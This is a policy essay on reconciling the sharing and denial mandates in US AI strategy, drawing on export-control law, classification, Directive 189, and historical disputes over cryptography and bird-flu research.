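# Managing openness and secrecy in one national AI strategy

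## The two mandates and the things they govern

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing, using and regulating artificial intelligence. Such plans often give government agencies two kinds of instruction. A sharing mandate is a law, order or plan that directs agencies to make research, data, models or computing power widely available. A denial mandate directs them to keep a technology from named rivals. Open research spreads discoveries quickly, while withholding technology keeps it out of a rival's weapons. The two mandates conflict when they apply to the same object, because a model that everyone can download is also available to the rival. The conflict shows most fully in the United States, which has issued both kinds of mandate and runs every instrument that either needs, from research grants to export licences and formal secrecy.

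The tension appears even within single documents. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with a presidential call for “unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance”, and a few pages later a chapter favours open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The plan describes open-weight models as free “for anyone in the world to download and modify”. It leaves the decision to release them with the developer, and calls for the federal government to create “a supportive environment” for them.

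The plan's later chapters, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contain more measures of both kinds. On the sharing side, the White House recommends requiring federally funded researchers to disclose the non-sensitive, non-proprietary datasets that AI models use in their work. On the denial side, it wants the Commerce Department and others to explore building location checks into advanced chips to make sure the chips are not in “countries of concern”. It wants new export controls on the component sub-systems of chip-making equipment, because existing controls mostly cover only the major machines. It also wants allies to adopt the American controls and “not backfill”, meaning not sell what the United States withholds, and suggests tariffs on allies that do backfill.

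The White House argues that the two mandates belong together because open models could become global standards in business and research, which gives them “geostrategic value”. On this view, releasing models helps the United States compete with China. The argument has some force where foreign firms would otherwise build on Chinese models. But Chinese laboratories can download the American models too, and the plan contains no test for deciding when the benefit to them outweighs the influence gained. The closest it comes is an instruction to work with industry to “appropriately balance” dissemination against national security.

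A year later, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) followed the same pattern but put more weight on protection. The White House science office, OSTP, wrote it to meet a legal requirement that follows each new National Security Strategy. It states that American research “remains open” and tells agencies to roll back excessive secrecy that “unnecessarily constrains participation” and to recruit top global talent. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* pointed out that the recruitment goal departs from the administration's complaint a year earlier that such talent undercuts American workers. The strategy also includes automated vetting of research proposals and a ban on funding fundamental research at high-risk entities. It promises to update export controls as new risks emerge, reduce outdated ones, and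 protect Americans' sensitive data, partly because foreign actors could train AI on it.

The stated principle, to "protect without inhibiting the productivity and agility" of research, is an aspiration that settles no particular case. The 2026 text gives agencies no guidance on open models. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text's 24 pages mention neither open weights nor open-source software, and that OSTP still owed a separate plan for AI. An official reading the two documents together would have to guess whether the encouragement of 2025 still stood.

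### The legal terms

Classification is formal secrecy that restricts information to people with a clearance and a need to know. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set four conditions for it. An authorised official must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, including weapons, intelligence and scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause. The expected damage determines the level, from Confidential (damage) through Secret (serious damage) to Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Officials must not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to do so. The order also prohibits classifying basic research that has no clear relation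 to national security. An AI model that a private company develops without government involvement would ordinarily fall outside the order, because the government neither owns nor controls it.

Export controls require a government licence before certain items, software or technology, including private property, can go to a foreign country or person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Its rules mainly cover these goods but also apply to some purely civilian items. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. According to *Part 730*, the general introduction to the BIS regulations, only a relatively small percentage of exports need a licence application. The rules can also cover resale from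 one foreign country to another and some foreign products made with American technology.

If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign person in its own office, US law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology can be released through visual inspection, conversation or written exchange. If the person is an Indian engineer, the company needs a licence to share the technology when sending it to India would require one and no exception applies, according to the bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs*. If the engineer has since become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom, the requirements for exports to the United Kingdom apply instead, and if the engineer holds a US green card, the deemed-export rule does not apply. Hiring the engineer requires no export licence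 in any of these cases. The bureau reasons that working side by side in a laboratory is the most effective way to pass on technical know-how. Most university research is unaffected by the rule, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*.

One reason is the published exemption, under which information already available to the public is not subject to export control. The text in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, current to August 2026, covers unclassified technology and software that someone has made public without restricting its further spread, for example through an open library, an open conference or a public website. Submitting a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal also counts if the author intends publication. The general test depends on what the holder did with the information, not on how dangerous it is. There are two exceptions, for certain encryption software and for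 files ready to feed into a machine that makes a gun. Both concern files that do something when run, which a scientific article does not. Model weights are arguably closer to the gun file than to the article, which gives anyone who wants to add a third exception an obvious argument for it.

A related exclusion protects fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Results that the researchers intend to publish are outside export control, but the inputs may not be. Under a note to Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), the exclusion does not cover controlled technology that someone releases in order to do the research. A university team may therefore publish its results and still need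 a licence to show a visiting student the controlled design of one of its instruments.

### Six things a strategy can share or withhold

These devices act on different objects, which behave differently once they leave the holder's control. The answers to the two questions in the middle columns determine how serious a mistake is.

| Thing | Can others copy it at no cost? | Can the holder undo a release? | What governs it in the United States |
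|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings | Yes | No | Published exemption and fundamental-research exclusion; classification where the government owns or controls the work |
| Data | Yes | No | Data Security Program for Americans' sensitive data; controlled access (approved users only, under conditions) for restricted federal data |
| Model weights | Yes, though running a large model takes chips | No | Mostly the developer's own choice; export licences can reach unpublished weights |
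| Hosted access (using a model that stays on its developer's servers) | No; every use costs the provider computing power | Yes for future use, no for outputs already saved | Company terms of use; export licences, as in June 2026 |
| Chips and computing power | No | Rented power, yes; chips, hardly, once shipped | BIS export licences; NAIRR, the federal programme that gives researchers computing power, for sharing |
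| People's participation | No | In part: access can end, but the person keeps what they learned | Deemed-export licences, visas, security clearances, conditions on research grants |

A government that withholds findings, data or weights can still release them later, but it cannot undo a release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about weights, which leave the developer's control on publication. This is a reason for caution, but delay can also do irreversible harm, such as when outside researchers miss the chance to run experiments, and withholding achieves little if somebody else publishes the equivalent. The federal government has so far mostly left the choice to developers. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House was exempting open-weight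 models made by US companies even from its voluntary safety review.

Hosted access is the easiest of the six to take back, but it can be hard to withdraw from only some users. Khawam recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer in the world. A provider also cannot recall the answers that users have saved, and a rival can use those for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

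Computing power belongs in the same row as chips because a customer barred from buying chips can rent access to them. For years American rules focused on hardware shipments. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that, as a result, Chinese companies used American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and a member of Congress complained that physical controls did not apply to the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule mainly requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries,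 including China.

The same substitution can happen between rows. A laboratory that cannot get enough chips to train a strong model may download one. If it cannot download the model, it may pay for hosted access and distil it, or hire somebody who worked on it. If an agency sets the rule for its own row without considering the others, laboratories will probably be able to get around that rule through another row. The Action Plan comes close to inviting this, because it supports location checks on chips but also encourages the release of models that anyone, anywhere, may download.

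### Safety research and its inputs

Safety research is work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and hard to misuse, and on testing whether they are. It draws on every row of the table. Researchers need a model's weights to see what happens inside it, training data to learn where a behaviour came from, and chips for both. They need hosted access to test a commercial system as the public uses it. They also depend on other people's published findings, including findings about how safeguards fail, and on colleagues, some of whom will be foreign nationals. The White House accepts much of this in the Action Plan, which calls open models essential for academic research because rigorous experiments often need weights and training data. The plan also proposes a Pentagon-led research programme on interpretability (explaining why a model does what it does), control, and robustness against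 attack. The 2026 strategy includes “Interpretability and control” and “Adversarial robustness and AI security” in its list of critical technologies in which agencies must maintain American leadership. That may bring money, but it may also tempt officials to keep safety methods from China, although Americans have an interest in Chinese models being safe too.

### Three aims of denial

Governments deny technology to others for military advantage, for a commercial lead, and to prevent misuse. Official texts often combine these reasons. The Action Plan's introduction warns in a single sentence against technology being “misused or stolen”, and the 2026 strategy warns of theft that could impair “economic and military strength and competitiveness”. The law separates the reasons more carefully. The stated purposes of export control include limiting the military capability of certain countries and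 stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Obama's order on classification forbade officials to use secrecy to “restrain competition”, while the 2026 strategy lists economic competitiveness among the things export controls support. An official who wants to protect a company's lead can therefore use export controls but not classification.

The separation matters because a rule that serves one aim can be useless for another. Limits on chip sales to China may slow the training of models for the Chinese military, but they do nothing about a fraudster in Ohio with a downloaded model. Screening customers for dangerous requests could stop the fraudster if the model is hosted, but would do little against a foreign intelligence service that steals the weights. The June 2026 directive sorted users by nationality, which makes some sense against a rival state but very little against misuse,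 because it covered allied researchers but not American misusers.

Maintaining a commercial lead adds another conflicting demand, because firms keep that lead by selling. The Action Plan calls for exporting the full range of American AI, including hardware and models, to every country willing to join an American alliance. Each such sale puts chips in one more place from which somebody might divert them. The November 2026 rule therefore added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, reducing sales somewhat.

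Preventing misuse is the hardest of the three, since it requires keeping a capability from everyone who might abuse it, not just a few named states. Martin Chorzempa, an analyst quoted in WorldECR (2025), argued that if Chinese firms keep publishing open models close behind the best closed American ones, “advanced capabilities will proliferate no matter what the US does”. If he is right, withholding American weights would do little to prevent misuse. It might still protect a company's revenue, and limits on chips could still hold back a rival army, which needs computing power to run even a free model at scale.

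## Setting the default: open unless classified, or secret unless released

Officials never look at most of the research a country produces, so the most important rule is the one that applies when nobody has made a decision. Under a secrecy default, a finding stays closed until an official releases it, while under an open default it circulates until an official has grounds to stop it. A secrecy default would therefore keep most research closed, although it might seem safer because a government cannot undo a release. The United States applies the secrecy default to nuclear weapons and the open default to nearly everything else.

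### Secret from conception

During the Second World War, officials split American research projects among small groups that could not exchange results. Vannevar Bush, who had directed the effort, called for the prompt release of classified work once the war ended, according to *What is Basic Research?*, a history of the term. Congress made an exception for atomic research in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called restricted data. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Data could leave it only if the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm.

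Under the Atomic Energy Act, a nuclear weapon design is restricted data from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a physicist working at home with no clearance and no government money. Lawyers therefore call the category "born secret". Ordinary classification begins only when an official decides on it. Congress rewrote the act in 1954, largely so that private companies could build reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission to release whatever could be published without "undue risk", but it kept the category and left the burden of proof on those who wanted information released.

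*The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, tested the rule in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from unclassified reading, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued to stop publication. In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article amounted to a do-it-yourself guide, but he granted a preliminary injunction anyway. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom to publish, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

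The injunction lasted about six months. In that time a researcher found reports containing similar material on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake. Then a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of bomb design, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its suit and the magazine ran the article. No appeal court ruled on whether the government may enforce the born-secret rule against a private citizen who works from public sources.

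Applying the same default to some part of AI research would therefore require a new statute, because the president's classification power does not reach private work, and that statute would raise the question the *Progressive* case left open. Secrecy would also be harder to maintain than in 1946, when few people outside government worked on bomb design and a stolen design was of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium. Companies and universities do most AI research, and their staff move between them. The Trump administration's memo of June 2026 is more modest. It tells agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres behind them from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*), which leaves companies' researchers free to publish.

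### The campus scare and the Corson panel

Around 1980 US officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American military technology, partly from campuses. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer And National Security Issues* (1982) summarised recent CIA disclosures, according to which Soviet and East European intelligence services had acquired enough American technology to pose a significant threat to national security. Some people argued that the Soviet Union could not have made its relative gains without Western technology. Officials began to intervene in scientific conferences. In 1980 they made the organisers of a meeting on bubble memory, a type of computer storage, withdraw invitations to Soviet-bloc scientists. In 1982 researchers pulled about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected.

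Meanwhile the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much university research, sponsored a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), accepted that a great deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union and that some exchange visitors had abused their position. But it found a "strong consensus" that universities and open scientific communication had been the source of very little of the problem. A subpanel on the intelligence evidence agreed about the past, but warned that the intelligence community saw a clear trend towards greater Soviet-bloc effort to acquire basic technology from universities.

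The panel's recommendation has become a slogan, "high walls around narrow areas". Its reasoning was that the United States stays ahead mainly by producing new results faster than rivals can absorb the old ones, and that secrecy slows this down. Most university research should be free of any restriction. Where the case for secrecy was strong, the government should classify. For a few grey areas in between, the panel allowed light restrictions, on condition that a technology met all four of its tests:

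- The field is moving quickly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- The technology has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the rival a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with controls as secure as its own.

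Even in a grey area, the government could do little more than bar nationals of certain countries from taking part directly and read manuscripts while journals were considering them. Officials would have 60 days to ask for changes, which the researchers could refuse.

Much of modern AI meets the first two tests, and some of it arguably meets the third. Most of it fails the fourth, because Chinese laboratories publish strong work of their own. Unpublished know-how about training the largest models might still pass, but companies hold this know-how, and the panel was not asked about companies. Adopting the four tests unchanged would be a reasonable choice for a strategy.

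The report's evidence is a limited guide to China. It rested on what American intelligence had detected, and the panel doubted how much the Soviets could use what they obtained. China's laboratories can use almost anything they read, but they also produce more research that Americans would want to read, so Americans would lose more by restricting exchange. Donovan (cited below) repeats an Australian institute's finding that Chinese institutions lead in 57 of 64 critical technology fields.

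Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, revived the Corson idea in 2022 as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a short list of technologies. Such a list is hard to keep short. The critical-technology list in the White House strategy of August 2026 is supposed to be narrower than a list of everything relevant to national security, but its AI entry covers foundation models, planning and reasoning, robotics, multi-agent systems and perception, which is most of the field. The administration wrote the list to set priorities for research and leadership. An official who used it to decide what to restrict would restrict most of AI.

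### Directive 189

President Reagan set the default for university research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, a definition the export rules closely follow. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies are to classify the information. An agency must decide whether to classify before it awards a grant or contract, and must review its awards periodically afterwards. It may not otherwise restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research,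 "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

Reagan's directive restricted the government more than the Corson panel had proposed. The panel wanted a small grey zone with mild restrictions, but the directive left agencies no such zone to use on their own authority. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), an article on risky virus research, describes the result as a choice between open publication and classification, with nothing in between. Officials who disliked a finding in an unclassified project could not ask for a redacted version unless they invoked export controls. This limit became awkward in the influenza dispute of 2012.

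Universities were relieved, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the directive and the memorandum circulated with it contained a loophole through which the administration could reassert control. The closing exception for statutes is an obvious way to do so, since it covers export control law and any condition that Congress later attaches to research money.

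The directive is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it restricts only the government. It does not require companies such as OpenAI or Google to publish anything, and it would not protect them if Congress decided to regulate what they publish.

### The ground that grew up in between

A category between open and classified existed before Reagan signed. In November 1984 the Department of Defense's *DODD 5230.25* (1984) limited certain unclassified technical data under export control to American contractors who had certified that they qualified to receive it. The directive applied even to data that had been declassified. Other agencies invented labels such as "sensitive but unclassified" and "for official use only", and by the 2000s there were more than a hundred. In 2010 President Obama replaced them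 with a single category, controlled unclassified information. According to a later National Academies volume, this "has blurred the lines for fundamental research".

The label usually comes with a contract. The University of Texas at Austin's *Controlled Research Support Program* explains that a sponsor may restrict who can see the data or technical information it provides and how the university stores and shares it, or may place such restrictions on the project's own results. Stony Brook University's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* says that most fundamental research there involves no CUI. A standard Defense Department contract clause also forbids contractors to release unclassified information about a project without the contracting officer's approval. Fundamental research is exempt only if the officer has determined in writing that the project qualifies.

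A research project loses its exclusion from export control, even if nobody has classified it, once the researchers accept restrictions for proprietary or security reasons. A sponsor may briefly review a manuscript to protect a patent or its own confidential data, but the project loses the exclusion if the university lets the sponsor veto publication. It generally also loses the exclusion if the university agrees to security conditions on who may work on the project or see its results. The deemed-export rule can then cover the results, even when a professor explains them to her own foreign doctoral student.

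These restrictions cost money. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*, a report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, uses figures for the University of Oklahoma. A warehouse-type building for controlled unclassified experiments cost about $2 million, and an office building secure enough for classified work cost $7 million. With running costs and four full-time security staff, a programme spending $1–3 million a year on research might spend about the same amount on security. The Association of American Universities (AAU) and four other higher-education bodies have asked for fundamental research to be excluded from a proposed government-wide contract rule on controlled information. Congress, by contrast, used the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to require NSF to plan how to identify research areas that may involve controlled or classified information, according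 to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* (2026).

JASON had considered the principle in 2019, in *Fundamental Research Security*, which NSF commissioned amid concern about China. It advised the government to reaffirm Directive 189 and not to use new categories of controlled information to partly restrict areas of basic science. It saw undisclosed foreign ties mostly as a matter of research integrity. One practical reason it gave for relying on classification was that officials can make the case that a technology matters to national security far more simply than they can estimate its economic impact. The report also held that nobody can control the general kind of knowledge that fundamental research produces. That is probably right for a published theorem or training method, but less obvious for a large dataset or a set of model weights from the same grant.

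### Protecting money or protecting ideas

Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* for the Federation of American Scientists, supports the open default but thinks the government has stopped operating the half of it that protects secrets. Donovan was responsible for research security in the White House science office. Since 2021 the main instrument has been National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which makes grant applicants disclose their foreign ties. An agency that dislikes those ties refuses the money, but the applicant can still take the idea to another funder, including a foreign one. In Donovan's words, the memorandum "protects the government's money from people" and leaves the research itself exposed. The usual example is Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States detained and deported in the 1950s and who then built China's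 missile programme.

Meanwhile, the agencies that fund most university science cannot classify new information. Donovan writes that NSF and the National Institutes of Health have no officials who can classify at the Top Secret or even the Secret level, so they must refer a worrying result to another agency. Donovan has been told that such reviews almost never happen. Directive 189 assumes that an agency will determine, before each award, whether the work should be secret. If NSF cannot determine this, "open unless classified" means "open", and officials who are uneasy about that turn to vetting rules and controlled-information labels. Universities are unsure what the labels cover and tend to interpret them as cautiously as possible.

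Donovan proposes giving the heads of the funding agencies classification authority and applying the definition of fundamental research more strictly. This would supply the missing half, but it would require secure rooms and cleared staff and lead to some overclassification. It would not solve the problem of the rejected applicant, because the government can classify only what it owns, controls or has paid for, which excludes a proposal it turned down. Donovan therefore concludes that the government sometimes has to fund an idea to control it, even when the partners are "less than ideal", which many security officials would find uncomfortable. Export controls can cover an unfunded idea, but only until its author publishes it, and Donovan thinks their record of containing knowledge is dismal.

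### Whether the directive still holds

As far as the public record shows, no president has revoked Directive 189, and it is still in force in December 2026. Condoleezza Rice, as national security adviser, confirmed it in 2001, and the Defense Department restated it in 2010. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, cites the directive by number and date to define fundamental research in the table its offices use to review grant proposals.

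But that table also shows that the directive now governs much less than it did. Reviewers look at the applicant's affiliations, funding, patents and co-authors, and the department bars money for work with anybody on a long series of lists. These rules concern people more than findings, and several of them come from Congress, so they fit within the exception for statutes. The White House strategy of August 2026 bases its research-security chapter on Memorandum 33 and does not mention the directive. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that in December 2026 research groups were still contesting a softened set of NSF limits on foreign partnerships. A strategy that relies on the directive should restate it, because the directive is presidential policy rather than a statute and a later president could withdraw it with a signature.

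### What each default would do to safety research

Most safety research is unclassified and looks like ordinary computer science. It includes methods for finding out what a model has learned, tests of whether it behaves the same when unobserved, and ways of training it to refuse. Under a secrecy default, most of the people who could check this work would be unable to see it, because many are foreign nationals and many of the rest work in universities that refuse restricted projects. Secrecy can also create hazards. Donovan retells the physicist Richard Feynman's story about the wartime bomb project, in which staff separating uranium at Oak Ridge lacked the physics known at Los Alamos. Production ran into trouble and a major accident was possible until Feynman and others persuaded the government to let the staff know what they were handling. An operator who does not know how an AI model fails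 is in a similar position.

The open default also causes problems for research on dangerous capabilities. In a study of how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, the method and overall score may be safe to publish while the prompts and answers are harmful. The author may choose to withhold the harmful part. If the sponsor requires this, however, the university has accepted a restriction for security reasons, and the whole project may lose its status as fundamental research, which raises licence questions for every foreign student on it. If the model's answers concern nuclear weapon design, they may be restricted data regardless of who ran or funded the test.

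Directive 189 already offers a workable answer by having agencies decide before the award whether to classify research. An agency can fund the method and the aggregate results as an open project and put the dangerous material into a separate classified one with its own staff. Only a funder with the authority to classify can do this, so Donovan's proposal matters more for AI safety than for most of science. Officials would also have to avoid labelling the whole subject as sensitive. If NSF used the 2026 critical-technology list, which includes interpretability, to choose fields for controlled-information rules, a group studying how to detect deception in a model could face handling requirements designed for weapons work.

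## Deciding whether a finding may be published

An agency that decides before an award whether a project should be secret will sometimes be wrong, because nobody knows in advance what an experiment will find. Someone then has to decide whether a finished result may be published, often when the manuscript is already at a journal. American officials have done this in public twice, over cryptography from 1977 and over bird flu from 2011. Both times they began by trying to restrict particular papers, but they ended up controlling exported products in cryptography and funding for experiments in biology.

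### Cryptography

Governments did almost all the world's work on codes until the 1970s. Then academics worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely over an open line without first agreeing on a secret key. Martin Hellman, one of its inventors, and two of his students were due to present work at a symposium at Cornell University in October 1977, according to Stanford CIS, a law-school centre on internet policy. Before the meeting, its organiser, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), received a warning by letter that the cryptography papers could expose the IEEE and the authors to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act.

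The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Corson panel's report, describes what followed. The IEEE went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress anything, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

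Officials also used patent secrecy orders and grant conditions to control publication. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who wanted to patent an encryption device, not to reveal its principles to anyone but federal agents. The penalty for disobeying was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons, end date or way to appeal, and the government withdrew the order that June after protests. NSF let the NSA comment on cryptography grant proposals but would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA cipher, and suggested that they talk to the NSA about funding instead. NSF funded both. Adleman's award letter required him to show NSF any result that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days before publishing it. Rivest's university,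 MIT, found this condition unacceptable and negotiated different wording.

The American Council on Education set up a nine-member group, including the NSA's general counsel, to find an arrangement that both sides could accept. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. It proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The NSA would return them promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could still ignore the advice or choose not to send the NSA their manuscripts. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It raised concerns about two, and both were settled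 to everyone's satisfaction.

The NSA was not entirely happy with a voluntary system because it could miss the one "blockbuster" paper that reported a radical breakthrough. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. Wallerstein was cautious about copying the system elsewhere. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency also used cryptography itself. AI has many thousands of papers a year and no reviewer who knows the whole field as well. Voluntary review could still suit a small part of AI research, such as studies of how much a model helps someone build a weapon.

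After failing to control research, the government used export law to control products. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) gives an account unfriendly to the government, and Diffie was Hellman's co-inventor. The law treated encryption as a munition, so each foreign sale needed its own licence naming the customer. A deal in 1992 gave quick approval to some products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could then crack in about a month. At about the same time, Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program with much longer keys, and a federal grand jury investigated for over a year before dropping the case. MIT's press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not object, since it controlled code on a disk but not on paper.

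As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that he needed an arms-export licence for the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper, although in 1995 they conceded that the paper did not need one. Bernstein challenged the rules in court. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit appeal judges ruled in his favour. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint (censorship in advance), which US courts presume to be unconstitutional.

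The judges also set out what a lawful licensing scheme would need:

- a short, fixed time limit on any restraint;
- prompt review by a court;
- a government that has to go to court itself and prove its case.

The encryption rules failed on these points because officials had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, after which there was no time limit, and no court could review a final refusal. The majority called its holding narrow and added that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was more like a tool than like speech, because most people export it to use it, not to discuss it. That objection is stronger for model weights, because people don't read them.

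The opinion never became a precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein continued his suit against the new rules. On his website, cr.yp.to, he says that the government backed away from them at a hearing in October 2002 and that the judge then dismissed the case as premature. The three conditions survive the opinion's withdrawal because they come from an older Supreme Court case on film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*. Any rule requiring AI researchers to get permission before publishing should include these conditions from the start.

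The Bureau of Export Administration, now BIS, ended the dispute with *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Key length mostly stopped mattering, and anyone could post encryption source code online without review if they sent the bureau the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. The bureau expected this to take five minutes. Diffie and Landau thought the requirement pointless, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. The government dropped most of it in March 2021, according to Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021), and BIS now requires notice only for "non-standard cryptography". A notification requirement for AI has some appeal because it would keep officials informed without giving them a veto. It should have an expiry date, since the encryption requirement lasted 21 years.

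Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the government's retreat. Online commerce needed strong encryption, and foreign firms were willing to supply it. Loose groups of programmers around the world were writing software that no company controlled, and they could add encryption to an American program after it had left the country. The government itself wanted to buy secure commercial software. Officials also could not separate military from civilian use, because a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. The policy weakened security for Americans at home, because companies that earned more than half their revenue abroad rarely bothered to make a stronger domestic version. Some researchers also censored themselves. Export control slowed products, which have sellers and customers, far more than it slowed ideas. Even so, Diffie and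 Landau judge that it held back the widespread use of encryption for forty of its fifty years.

### Bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, announced at a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who works in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that the US government had paid for both projects. H5N1 had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Both teams had already submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* when officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on research that others could misuse, to review them.

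The board had no power to stop publication, but in December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish both papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board judged that the benefits, such as better vaccines and monitoring of wild birds for dangerous mutations, did not justify the risk of misuse. Approved researchers would still receive the full text. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* found no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission.

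The plan lasted about three months. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 ended with a letter from 22 scientists and officials in 11 countries calling for full publication. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts with more information on how easily the viruses spread. In March it voted for publishing both in full, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Its consensus was that the work was less dangerous than it had first seemed. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns gave as a further reason that there was no good international way to pass the details to people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job. Classifying the papers, the main restriction that Directive 189 allowed, would have shut out foreign flu laboratories.

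After this, officials moved the decision to the funding stage. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes a March 2012 policy that gave extra scrutiny to proposals involving any of 15 listed agents and any of seven risky effects. The policy would have covered both flu projects. In 2013 the health department added seven conditions for experiments that make H5N1 spread between mammals. The first, which Epstein considers the most important and calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, is that the virus must be one that could arise in nature. Otherwise, the research would mainly protect people from a danger it had created.

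In 2014 federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, except where the work was urgently necessary. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review procedure. In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the separate policies into one. Epstein criticises the 2024 text for omitting the No Blue Sky principle and notes that, like all its predecessors, it covered only government-funded work.

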